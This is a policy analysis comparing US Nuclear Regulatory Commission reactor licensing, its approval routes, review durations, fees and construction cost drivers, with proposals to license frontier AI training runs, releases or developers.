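# Reactor Review Times and Frontier AI Release Cycles: Could Licensing Keep Up?

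## What a reactor licence covers and what an AI licence would cover

Licensing is a form of regulation in which a company needs the government's permission before it does something hazardous. In the United States, no company may build or run a civilian power reactor without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since 2023, a number of researchers, senators and AI executives have proposed licensing frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some of the researchers cite the NRC as an example to learn from.

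A common objection to licensing AI is that it would be too slow. The NRC has taken from under a year to nearly nine years to review a reactor application, while leading AI companies release new models every few weeks or months. These figures are hard to compare without knowing what each licence permits. The NRC can approve a design, a site or a whole plant. An AI licence could likewise apply to a training run, the release of a finished model, or the company that makes it.

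### What the NRC approves

The NRC must find "reasonable assurance of adequate protection of public health and safety", a standard explained in the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023). The applicant must make the case with analyses and test data, which the agency's staff then check. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, an independent group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, also examines each application and advises the five commissioners. For a construction permit, a three-member licensing board holds a public hearing as well.

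The older route to a licence, called Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, has two steps. The company first applies for a construction permit. At this stage NRC staff look closely at the site (its geology, its weather, the people living nearby) but need only a general description of the reactor. During construction, the company applies for an operating licence, which it must hold before it loads fuel. This application must include the final design and the operating and emergency procedures. The company can therefore start building before all the technical work is complete, but it runs the risk, as the National Academies point out, that the NRC may demand extensive changes to a nearly finished plant. Every US power reactor before Vogtle 3 and 4, two units in Georgia, went through Part 50.

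In 1989 the NRC added a second route, Part 52, which settles most questions before construction begins. The main licence under Part 52 is the combined licence, which joins a construction permit and an operating licence. The application contains essentially the same information as an operating licence application, plus a list of inspections and tests with criteria for passing them. The company may load fuel only after the plant is built and the NRC has verified that it meets those criteria.

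Part 52 also lets a company settle some questions before it has decided to build anything. An early site permit approves a location without specifying a reactor. In a design certification, the NRC approves an essentially complete reactor design without tying it to a location. It does this by writing a regulation, with a public comment period. A later application for a combined licence can cite the certification, the site permit or both, and the NRC does not reopen what it decided there. By February 2025 the NRC had certified seven designs, according to its list of *Design Certification Applications for New Reactors*.

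A standard design approval resembles a certification but is less binding. The NRC's staff issue it, without a rulemaking, for a whole design or major portions of one. Under the rule on *Finality of standard design approvals*, the staff and the advisory committee must rely on the approval in later reviews unless there is significant new information or other good cause. The commissioners and the licensing board may still disagree with it.

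| Approval | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | Building a plant at a given site, from a general description of the design | The final design and all of operation |
| Operating licence | Running that plant, with its final design and procedures | Little beyond continuing oversight |
| Combined licence | Building and running a plant at a given site | Proof that the finished plant matches the licence |
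| Early site permit | A site, for one or more reactors | The choice of reactor |
| Design certification | A complete standard design, for any number of plants | The site, and permission to build |
| Standard design approval | A final standard design or major portions of it | The same, and the commissioners' own judgement |

These differences matter for any claim about how fast the NRC works. A construction permit review puts off many of the design questions that a design certification review has to answer, so a quick permit after a slow certification does not show that the agency has speeded up. A combined licence that cites a certified design should also go faster than one that does not, since the NRC has already reviewed the design. The total regulatory time from a new design to a running reactor is the sum of the review times for each approval along a given route, minus any overlap.

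Certification fixes a reactor's design early. The NRC can alter a certified design only on narrow grounds, such as a need to assure adequate protection of the public, which gives the vendor some security. But at Vogtle the builders found during construction that the design needed significant modifications, and the National Academies count this among the reasons the project ran late and over budget. A fixed design would be even more awkward for an AI model that its developer keeps adjusting after release.

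The NRC is still changing its rules. In March 2026 it finalised a third route, Part 53, more than a year before the legal deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Part 53 suits reactors other than the traditional water-cooled kind. It is optional and leaves the older routes in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). It keeps the same types of approval, so the table still applies. In July the NRC (2026) proposed a further overhaul of nearly every stage from design approval to decommissioning.

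### How the NRC came to be a model for AI

The proposal to license AI began outside reactor regulation. Andrew Tutt's 2017 law review article "An FDA for Algorithms", cited in *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), took the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model. The idea reached Congress in 2023, when Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate committee that "we need a licensing regime". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also spoke in favour of licensing. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which a developer would keep its licence only if it tested models before deployment and reported incidents.

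*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out the proposal more fully than any other early work. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They observed that governments already require licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that frontier AI might come to warrant them too. They did not single out nuclear power.

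Salvador then developed a detailed scheme based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. He called the general method "approval regulation", under which a company may not sell a product, and in some cases may not develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal challenges that such a scheme would face in American courts, added the NRC to the other two agencies as a model. Mark and Scher draw on the FAA for certification, the FDA for control at successive stages of development, and the NRC for the requirement that a plant include features to prevent accidents after construction. For AI, the counterparts they suggest to those features are isolating systems from outside networks and guarding against the theft or escape of a model.

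Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Many of them deal with weapons, arms races and treaties. Work on domestic safety regulation is relatively new, and researchers in this area treat the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for an oversight body. They also borrow the idea of "affirmative safety" from nuclear regulation, which requires the developer to show that certain risks fall below a threshold set in advance. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, concede that a regulator cannot inspect a deep learning system against a rulebook as it can earlier technologies, but they still start from the expert agencies that regulate aviation and nuclear power.

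Hatz finds that these authors tend to recommend adapting the agencies' methods rather than copying them. Mark and Scher go further and ask Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of the ordinary rulemaking procedure because of the time it takes. Before a significant rule takes effect, the White House budget office may review the draft for up to 90 days, the public then has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take up to another 90 days to review the final text. That comes to seven or eight months if both reviews run their full length, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer the comments.

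This is the time it takes to write the rules, and a regulator could write them once and then apply them quickly to each new model. Certification of a reactor design is itself a rule, so approving a design that way means writing a new rule. An AI regulator that approved each model by rulemaking would be using the NRC's slowest procedure, and the proposals for AI do not call for that.

### Training runs, releases and developers

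Anderljung and colleagues distinguish two stages at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence would permit a developer to release a new frontier model widely if it had met a set of safety standards. This is a licence for the model itself, and they compare it to the approval of a drug for sale. A development licence would come earlier and might require the company to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before it begins a new training run.

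They argue for the earlier licence because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Someone can steal it, and the developer may already be using it internally or trying it out on a small scale, which blurs the line between development and deployment. They cite as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before a test flight, and the federal programme that registers most people who handle highly dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2023 they also thought that licensing the models of the day might be excessive, and they reserved licensing for activities that could cause large-scale harm where other regulation seemed inadequate.

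They mention only in a footnote that, at either stage, the government could license either the activity or the developer. Licensing the activity would require a decision for each training run or each release. Licensing the developer could allow it to release several models under the same permission. The NRC has no close equivalent to a developer licence. It judges whether an applicant is technically qualified to operate a plant, but only as part of reviewing that plant, and a company that has built one approved reactor still needs a licence for the next.

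Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, also considers licensing the hardware. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would obtain one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. In a simpler arrangement he describes, a single licence, granted before development starts, could carry conditions that last through training and release. In another, the government would require a licence only for deployment but could refuse it to a developer that had trained the model carelessly. Mark and Scher divide release into publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and offering access to the model through the developer's own servers. This division is useful for a regulator with little time, because a developer can cut off access to its servers but cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

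What a licence covers largely determines when the regulator does its review. In Salvador's scheme, any model that will use more than a set amount of computation needs a Training Authorization, for which the regulator considers the training timetable, the expected growth in capability and the security measures. While the model trains, the regulator lists the requirements for release and the company plans an experiment for each. After training, the company runs the experiments, the regulator checks the results, and a model that passes receives a card stating the conditions for its deployment. Only this last stage has to wait for the finished model. Under a pure deployment licence with no earlier contact, the entire review would fall between the end of training and the release.

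A licence to develop an AI model would be somewhat like a reactor's construction permit, and a licence to deploy one would be somewhat like an operating licence. But an operating licence covers one plant, while a deployment licence would cover every copy of the model. In that respect it resembles a design certification, which can apply to many plants, although a certification does not by itself allow anyone to build or run a reactor.

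When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, no US agency had the authority to license frontier models, and they concluded that Congress would have to create that authority by law. Any tests developers ran before release were voluntary, as Salvador had noted a year earlier.

If Congress did create a licence, Smith thinks that speed might be the regulator's most important attribute, because a frontier model is outdated much sooner than a reactor design. In September 2025 the NRC lengthened the life of a design certification from 15 years to 40. *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) gives as one reason that 15 years had not been long enough for operating experience to accumulate. The certification of the AP1000, the Westinghouse design in use at Vogtle, now runs to 2046, according to World Nuclear News' *Westinghouse welcomes NRC's licensing extension*. A vendor can spend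 several years in review and still have decades to sell the design. A frontier model may lead its field for a few months, and if a review took that long, competitors or the model's own developer would already have surpassed it by the time it was licensed.

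## How long reactor reviews take and where the time goes

The NRC's published review times often cover only part of the process. *Licensing Efficiencies*, an NRC web page on faster reviews, lists 18 months for TerraPower's application to build a reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. That period starts when the NRC accepted the application and ends when its staff finished their safety evaluation, three months before the commissioners voted. TerraPower filed the application in March 2024, according to POWER Magazine, and the commissioners approved the permit about two years later, on 4 March 2026.

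The time from acceptance of an application to the final decision is more useful for a comparison with AI. Below, "review time" means this period unless stated otherwise.

### The stages of a review

A review usually starts informally, years before the company applies. In voluntary pre-application talks, the company explains its design to the NRC's staff and can ask them to approve particular features or methods in advance. NuScale Power, a developer of small reactors, sent the NRC an analysis in July 2012 of where its design departed from the usual ways of meeting the rules, and applied for certification at the end of 2016. X-energy began talks about its Xe-100 reactor in 2018, according to chemXplore's *NRC Issues FONSI for Dow and X-energy Long Mott Nuclear Project*, and the application for the first plant came seven years later. The NRC does not count this period in its review times. Much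 of it overlaps with design work the company would have to do anyway, so not all of it is delay.

Once the company files, the NRC staff normally allow 60 days to decide whether to accept the application. They used to accept an application with enough information to begin a review, but now require enough to complete it, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews*, a 2016 staff report. A Korean design, the APR1400, failed this stricter test in December 2013. Its vendor filed again a year later, and the NRC accepted the new version in March 2015. The NRC's figures start from the second filing, so they leave out the year the vendor lost.

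The staff's safety review is normally the longest stage. For a design certification, it has six phases, some of which can overlap. The staff first write a preliminary evaluation and send the applicant formal questions, which the NRC calls requests for additional information. They then write a fuller evaluation that lists the issues still open, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews it. After the staff close those issues, the committee reviews the result and the staff issue the final version.

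An environmental review runs alongside the safety review. The NRC began its environmental review of Long Mott, a proposed plant of four Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, in June 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing milestone for Texas SMR plant*. It finished in under 12 months, POWER Magazine reported. The safety review went on until 30 October 2026, so the environmental review does not seem to have lengthened the total. A design certification is not tied to a site and leaves most environmental questions to a later application.

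For a construction permit, an early site permit or a combined licence, the law also requires a hearing even when nobody objects. Only the applicant and the NRC's staff take part. The hearing starts after the staff finish their review, so its full length is added to the total time. *Recommendations to Improve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Licensing and Approval Process* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2023) looked at 13 such cases that ended between 2009 and 2019, two of them for medical isotope plants. The hearings added four to seven months, most often six. None changed the staff's findings, although in two cases the commissioners added licence conditions, mainly because of the Fukushima accident. Since 2024 the NRC has relied mostly on written evidence, which shortens this stage.

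A member of the public can also challenge an application. If the licensing board admits the challenge, it holds a separate contested hearing, which can take a year or more, according to *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (Finan, 2025). Finan wrote the paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which works to speed up the spread of advanced reactors.

The commissioners decide last. Finan points out that the NRC's published schedules leave out the commissioners' review, and that they set no timetable for it. At Kemmerer, their review, the hearing and the vote took three months altogether, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower's Natrium Reactor*. A design certification ends with a rulemaking instead of a hearing. Once the staff have resolved the safety issues, they can start on the rule before the last phase of the safety review, but they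 cannot finish it until that phase is over.

### NuScale's first design

NuScale's first certification went through all the stages for a new design. The reactor is small and cools its core by natural circulation, without pumps. The NRC's *Application Review Schedule for the NuScale US600 Design* gives a date for each step up to the end of the safety review. The NRC received the application on 6 January 2017 and accepted it for review on 23 March.

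The first two phases lasted nearly 28 months, until July 2019. Two chapters of the evaluation, including the one on accidents, were still preliminary at that point. The advisory committee finished its first round the same day the staff finished phase two, so that round added no time. The staff then took another five months to close the open issues, and the committee's second round took more than seven months. The final safety evaluation came out on 28 August 2020, 11 days ahead of the target.

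The NRC had planned 42 months for the safety review and finished on time. But NuScale's certification also required a rule, which the NRC published in January 2023, 29 months after the staff finished their evaluation. That step alone took longer than the staff's entire review at Kemmerer. The staff's goal for small reactors, reaffirmed in their 2016 report, was 39 months from acceptance to the completed rule, but NuScale's took 70.

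| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance, March 2017 | Final safety evaluation, August 2020 | 41 months |
| Receipt, January 2017 | Final safety evaluation, August 2020 | Nearly 44 months |
| Acceptance, March 2017 | Certification rule, January 2023 | 70 months |
| Receipt, January 2017 | Certification rule, January 2023 | 72 months |
| Analysis sent in pre-application talks, July 2012 | Certification rule, January 2023 | About 10½ years |

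A defender of the NRC can therefore say that it reviewed NuScale's design in three and a half years, while a critic can say six or even ten. Six years is probably the fairest figure for a company that needs the certification before it can sell the reactor. But a customer could have begun preparing an application before the rule was final, so some of the last 29 months may not have been lost.

### Review times from 1989 to 2026

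The next table shows the total time from filing to decision for each review, and the time taken by the staff's safety review alone. Brackets show the planned safety review time for the recent cases. The figures for reviews that ended by 2014 come from the NRC staff's 2016 report. For the US460, NuScale's second design, the NRC lists only the length of the review.

| Design or plant | Approval | Filed | Decided | Filing to decision (months) | Staff safety review (months) |
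|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | Certification | Mar 1989 | May 1997 | 98 | 61 |
| System 80+ | Certification | Mar 1989 | May 1997 | 98 | 39 |
| AP600 | Certification | Jun 1992 | Dec 1999 | 90 | 69 |
| AP1000 | Certification | Mar 2002 | Jan 2006 | 46 | 27 |
| AP1000 amendment | Amended certification | May 2007 | Dec 2011 | 55 | 43 |
| ESBWR | Certification | Aug 2005 | Sep 2014 | 109 | 63 |
| NuScale, first design | Certification | Jan 2017 | Jan 2023 | 72 | 41 (42) |
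| NuScale US460 | Standard design approval | – | By Dec 2025 | – | 22 (24) |
| Kemmerer | Construction permit | Mar 2024 | Mar 2026 | 24 | 18 (27) |
| Clinch River | Construction permit | May 2025 | Sep 2026 | 16 | 11 (17) |
| Long Mott | Construction permit | Mar 2025 | Nov 2026 | 19 | 18 (18) |

The longest of these reviews was for the ESBWR, a boiling-water reactor from GE-Hitachi. It took just over nine years from filing, or about eight years and nine months from acceptance.

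The AP1000's review time is harder to summarise because the NRC reviewed the design twice. The first certification took under four years, partly because the staff could reuse conclusions from their review of the smaller AP600. Westinghouse then applied to amend the design, and the NRC approved the amendment in December 2011. Finan describes the whole period as nearly nine years, but March 2002 to December 2011 is nine years and nine months. That includes about 16 months between the first certification and the amendment application, when the staff were reviewing only some technical reports that Westinghouse had submitted in advance.

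The amendment also delayed the first plants. The NRC issued the combined licence for Vogtle 3 and 4 in February 2012, six weeks after the amended certification and almost ten years after Westinghouse first filed the AP1000 design. The NRC gives a total of 47 months for that licence, while Finan counts from August 2008 and gets about three and a half years.

The 2026 permits came much faster. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, wants to build a 300-megawatt reactor called the BWRX-300 at Clinch River in Tennessee. The NRC formally began its review in July 2025, its staff finished their safety evaluation in June 2026, and a public hearing followed in August. The NRC issued the permit in September, after 14 months and four months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026).

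Long Mott took slightly longer, at just under 18 months. The NRC accepted the application on 12 May 2025 and, according to Patel (2026) in *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR*, issued the permit on 9 November 2026. The permit came ten days after the final safety evaluation, compared with three months at Kemmerer.

NuScale's US460 is better evidence of a real improvement than a construction permit, which leaves the final design for later. The staff reviewed the US460's final design in 22 months, about half the time they spent on NuScale's first design. However, they already knew the company's technology, and the approval needed no rulemaking.

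### What caused the delays

Some applicants filed before their designs were ready. NuScale applied before it had finished its piping design or completed the tests for a new valve in the emergency cooling system, according to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022). NuScale ran the tests during the review, and they led to numerous changes to the valve system, which the staff then had to examine. The staff kept a list of 29 "highly challenging issues", some of which arose because the design or the evidence for it was incomplete.

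NuScale was also slow to answer questions. The NRC proposed a 30-day limit for each answer, but NuScale asked for 60 days and met that limit only about 70% of the time. Many of the late answers concerned the hardest issues. In 2020, a further design change delayed the end of the committee's second round from 23 June to 31 July.

Part of this time probably made the reactor safer. NuScale changed the design partly because boron, which absorbs neutrons, might spread unevenly when the emergency cooling system came on and let the chain reaction restart.

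Two other applicants did worse. The NRC accepted French firm AREVA's application for the US EPR in February 2008 and revised the schedule six times over the next five years. In 2013 the staff told AREVA that its digital control system was unnecessarily complex and that the company had not shown that the system's parts were independent enough of one another. AREVA asked the NRC to suspend the review in 2015. Mitsubishi sent 116 of its 163 technical reports for the US-APWR after the first year of the review and changed its method of earthquake analysis. It slowed the project in 2013 to concentrate on restarting Japanese reactors after Fukushima.

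Several combined licences took six to nine years in the 2010s. Finan attributes this largely to the applicants' own business decisions, since many cut back their investment when the market changed. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how fast the NRC could have worked.

New requirements caused some of the delay too. Finan attributes the AP1000 amendment to new rules on aircraft impacts. According to the NRC staff, Westinghouse also wanted to finish parts of the design, make it suitable for softer ground and correct errors, and the AP1000s then under construction in China kept leading to further changes. Finan adds that new requirements after Fukushima delayed the Vogtle licence. GE-Hitachi had a similar problem with the ESBWR, because the NRC revised Part 52 in 2007, two years after the company had filed, and changed its expectations of what an application should contain.

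An applicant can do little about this sort of delay. A slow regulator makes the problem worse, because a new rule is much more likely to come out during a nine-year review than during an 18-month one.

The NRC directly caused other delays. In 2006 it set up a new office for new reactors, which took over the ESBWR review partway through, and many reviewers changed. The staff then sent GE-Hitachi many questions in a short time. In late 2011 they asked for more evidence about the steam dryer, a component that had raised concerns at operating plants, and certification came almost three years later. Mitsubishi's review started slowly partly because the NRC had not budgeted for it.

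The NRC divided its NuScale review among specialist branches, and reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the safety of the whole reactor. They spent more effort on some topics than the risk justified. They also sent formal questions when it might have been better to audit NuScale's work first. The agency gave NuScale no estimate of the staff hours the review would take and then exceeded its own internal estimates.

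Neither the NRC nor Finan divides the months of a review among these causes. In 2016 the NRC staff planned to start publishing two figures. If an applicant asked for a year's pause in a 42-month review, for example, the "NRC safety review duration" would be 42 months and the "total review duration" 54. Publishing both would make it clearer who was responsible for the time taken, but wouldn't shorten the applicant's wait.

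The two sources also differ in emphasis. The NRC's staff concluded in 2016 that the certification process was sound if the applicant filed a good application and supported the review properly. Finan argues that many of the longest steps result from procedural choices that the NRC could change on its own. She says legal, management and advisory committee reviews have at times taken about a third of the schedule. Both sources have some interest in the answer, since the staff were assessing their own work and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance wants more reactors.

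The recent permits support Finan on the later stages. The first schedule for Kemmerer allowed nine months between the nearly final safety evaluation and the final one. The NRC then cut this to four months by running the management and advisory committee reviews in parallel with the staff's last revisions. For Clinch River it planned one month. The eight-month difference between Kemmerer's first schedule and Clinch River's is the best available estimate of how much delay came purely from the way the NRC arranged its work. These were still plans when Finan was writing in October 2025, but the staff have since finished all three reviews on time or early.

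Those savings would not have solved NuScale's problem. The first two phases took up 28 of the 41 months of its safety review, and their length depended heavily on how complete the design was and how quickly the company answered questions. X-energy seems to have learned from cases like this. Its *NRC Publishes 18-Month Review Schedule for Xe-100 Construction Permit Application* (2025) attributes the short schedule to a complete application and the company's earlier talks with the NRC.

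Political pressure also played a part. An executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to decide within 18 months, and Finan says this drove the change to the Kemmerer schedule. She believes the NRC has saved time without making its evaluations less thorough. She may be right, but it is too early to check, because nobody has yet built or run any of the three plants, and design problems can emerge as late as they did at Vogtle.

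### What "multi-year" describes in 2026

The three construction permits issued in 2026 took about 14, 18 and 22 months from acceptance to decision. None took much more than two years even counting from the day of filing, so "multi-year" no longer accurately describes a construction permit review. According to *NRC Regulatory Pathways and Licensing Readiness* (King, 2026), the NRC's staff now aim to finish their work on any application for a large conventional reactor within 18 months of accepting it, although that target does not include the commissioners' decision.

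The fastest case also relied on earlier regulatory work. The NRC had issued TVA an early site permit for Clinch River in 2019, and it could draw on the Canadian regulator's analysis of the same reactor. A review of a new design at a new site would probably take longer than 14 months.

The phrase still fits design certification, where NuScale's six years is the most recent result in the table. It also fits the whole path from first contact with the NRC to a running reactor. X-energy had been talking to the agency for about eight years by the time Long Mott got its permit, and the plant still needs an operating licence, as do Kemmerer and Clinch River. The NRC has not yet had to review an operating licence for any of these plants, so nobody knows whether the second step will be as quick as the first.

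At two of the three sites, the NRC is no longer holding up construction. Dow expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and, if it goes ahead, to start building later this decade, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). TVA has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating with partners over who will pay. A reactor developer can use much of the review period to finish its design, arrange finance and order parts, so a review of 14 or 18 months may delay the plant by much less than its full length. The developer of a finished AI model has far less left to do before release.

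## What reactor reviews cost and who causes the cost

People who say licensing makes nuclear power expensive may mean any of four costs. The NRC charges a fee for its review. The applicant spends money preparing the application and answering questions. During the wait, the applicant also has capital tied up in a design it cannot yet sell. Finally, regulation can make the plant more expensive to build. These costs range from tens of millions of dollars to billions, and an AI developer would face them in very different proportions.

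### NRC fees

The law requires the NRC to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills each applicant for the hours its staff spend on the application, plus the cost of any contractors. The NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025) gives the hours for six completed design certifications, which ranged from 108,000 to 257,104 and averaged 179,395. At the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, the average comes to:

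179,395 hours × $317 = about $57 million

Such reviews would have cost an estimated $34 million to $82 million in 2024. The estimate applies that year's rate to hours from older reviews, so it doesn't show what the companies actually paid. It also leaves out contractors and pre-application talks.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, lists the actual bills for reviews in *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018). In 2017 dollars, the completed certifications cost between $24 million, for the System 80+, and $78 million, for the ESBWR. The US-APWR review had cost $95 million by April 2015 and was still unfinished. Costs rose slightly less than fourfold over three decades according to the institute's table, though its text says more than fourfold, and they rose just over threefold for designs that the NRC certified.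 The institute blames reviewers for asking for more detail than they needed to judge safety. That can't fully explain the increase, because the vendors in the two most expensive reviews, for the US EPR and the US-APWR, caused many of their own problems.

NuScale had paid about $29 million after 14 months of its first review. It expected to pay $55 to $65 million by the end of the rulemaking, on top of $12 million for pre-application talks. The NRC had originally forecast $40 million. The institute thought the review should have been cheaper, since the design had a third as many safety systems as a large reactor. NRC staff sent NuScale fewer formal questions than the company had expected, partly because they relied more on audits, but this did not reduce the bill.

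The hourly rate has since risen to $337, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). More than half of that pays for overhead, so the rate rises when reviewers leave and the NRC has to spread its overhead over fewer billable hours. Since October 2025, advanced reactor applicants have paid a reduced rate, now $154, which covers only the direct cost of reactor staff. At that rate, the average certification would cost about $28 million.

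In October 2026 the NRC also began to cap its fees. The table compares the caps with the average cost of past reviews, again at the 2024 rate.

| Approval | Average staff hours | Average cost, with contractors where known | Standard cap | Cap for advanced reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification | 179,395 | $57m | $33.6m | $17.0m |
| Combined licence | 89,261 | $33m | $15.0m to $30.1m | $7.7m to $14.6m |
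| Early site permit | 29,104 | $12m | $8.1m | $4.8m |
| Construction permit | – | – | $18.3m | $10.0m |
| Operating licence | – | – | $21.7m | $10.7m |

The caps show how much faster the NRC expects to work. Each is a number of staff hours multiplied by the hourly rate, plus contract costs. If the two caps for a new design certification assume the same hours and contracts, they imply about 90,700 hours and $3 million of contract work. Those hours are half the historical average and fewer than in any of the six past reviews. NuScale Power (2020) put the first phase of its own review alone at 115,000 hours.

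If a review goes over the fee cap, taxpayers cover the extra cost, because the NRC cannot charge it to the applicant or to other licensees. The exception is "applicant failure". The NRC's staff guidance, *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), limits this to problems that a diligent applicant could have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that add substantial delay or work. Examples include asking for a pause and giving late or incomplete answers. The NRC will therefore have to decide who caused each overrun, which it did not do for the delays of the 2010s. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) objected to the caps when the NRC proposed them, citing legal limits on the agency's power to grant fee relief.

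### The applicant's own work

NuScale says it spent over $500 million and more than two million labour hours developing the information for its application. The application was over 12,000 pages long, and the company gave NRC auditors more than two million pages of supporting material. On these figures, the NRC's fees, including those for pre-application talks, were about 15% of what the company spent on its own work.

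Only part of the $500 million is a cost of regulation. NuScale had to design the reactor, calculate how it would behave in an accident and test its valves before anyone could sensibly build one. A utility or an insurer would have asked for much of the same evidence, and some of the work improved the design.

Applicants do other work mainly because of the review. By early 2018 NuScale had spent about $5 million supporting NRC audits, and it also had to write up its design in the NRC's format. *Recommendations to Improve Nuclear Licensing* (Burdick, Wagner and Gehin, 2025) reports that when choosing a site, applicants often build a weather tower and collect one to three years of data before they apply, even where they could use existing records.

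Nobody seems to have published how much of the $500 million went to work that only a regulator would have wanted. Fees and audit support alone come to over $70 million, so the review cost NuScale at least that much. If a quarter of the $500 million was work only a regulator would have wanted, adding it would bring the total to about $200 million. The quarter is a guess, but it seems more reasonable than either zero or the full amount.

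The federal government paid part of NuScale's costs. The Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design* (2020) credits the approval to more than $400 million of federal funding since 2014. The certification was less useful to NuScale than it might have been, because it covered a 50-megawatt module and the company planned to install 77-megawatt modules at its first plant, in Idaho, as Wesoff reported in *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval*. NuScale therefore needed a second review, which the NRC (2025) says it finished under budget.

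### The cost of waiting

A company that has already spent money on a design loses the return on that money for as long as it has to wait. If K is the capital tied up, r the annual cost of capital and m the number of months lost, then:

cost of waiting = K × [(1 + r)^(m/12) − 1]

For a short delay, this is close to K × r × m/12. Here m should be the net delay, which is the time the review adds before the product's release beyond what the company would have spent on other work anyway.

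NuScale waited 29 months between the NRC's final safety evaluation and the certification rule. Suppose it had $500 million tied up and its capital cost 8% a year. If it could do nothing useful in that time, the wait cost it about $102 million, which is more than all its expected NRC fees. If only half of the 29 months was net delay, the cost falls to $49 million. A start-up's investors would probably want a return of more than 8%.

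The same delay costs far more once construction has begun. At 8%, a month's delay costs about $3 million on $500 million of design work but $64 million on a plant that has already cost $10 billion. This is a good argument for settling questions before construction, as Part 52 tries to do.

The formula leaves out income the company would have earned during the delay. When the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the cost of reactor delays in 1979, it also counted the extra fuel needed to replace the missing electricity. For a plant ready to run, that fuel can be a large part of the total cost.

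A late licence adds no cost if the plant is finished even later. In 1981 the NRC expected the completed Shoreham reactor in New York to wait three months for an operating licence. The owner then moved the completion date from May to September 1982, which eliminated the projected licensing delay.

### Construction costs blamed on regulation

The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors were more than $16 billion over the estimate and seven years late, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Even the most expensive combined licence review in the NRC's data would have cost about $65 million at the 2024 rate, or 0.4% of that overrun. If regulation caused much of the overrun, it did so by changing the design or slowing work on the site.

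*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to measure what drove up the cost of building reactors. It uses a government database to divide the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items. Indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. Regulation was only part of the reason. The database's commentary mentions new safety rules, but also owners' reactions to them, rework, poor scheduling and low morale.

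The researchers then looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor. They used design drawings and labour data to calculate how much material prices, wages, wall thickness and the speed of work had each contributed to its rising cost between 1976 and 2017. They drew on patents, journal papers and worker surveys to assign each change to a cause. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety-related interference with construction, such as on-site inspection and quality checks.

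That 30% could be too low as a measure of regulation, because it leaves out design changes made partly for safety. For example, the AP1000's passive cooling needed a steel shell five times as thick as before. The 30% could also be misleading for the plant as a whole, since the containment building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987. Assigning a change to one cause also took a good deal of judgement. Bad management clearly mattered too. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for materials or tools.

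Other researchers compare groups of reactors and find a larger role for regulation. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which found that reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident had median costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants. Pielke attributes the increase to physical rework rather than financing, because the NRC ordered design changes in half-built plants. An earlier part of his series, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares 91 US reactors with 66 French ones. Some of the US plants under construction during the accident took 13 to 17 years to build. French costs rose less than US costs.

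Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2016 study, argues in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that regulation did raise American costs. But he also credits France, South Korea and China with holding costs down through state-owned industries that built standard designs. The international comparison is therefore hard to use as evidence about regulation, because ownership and standardisation also differed. The comparison around Three Mile Island is more convincing because it is limited to one country and identifies a specific mechanism.

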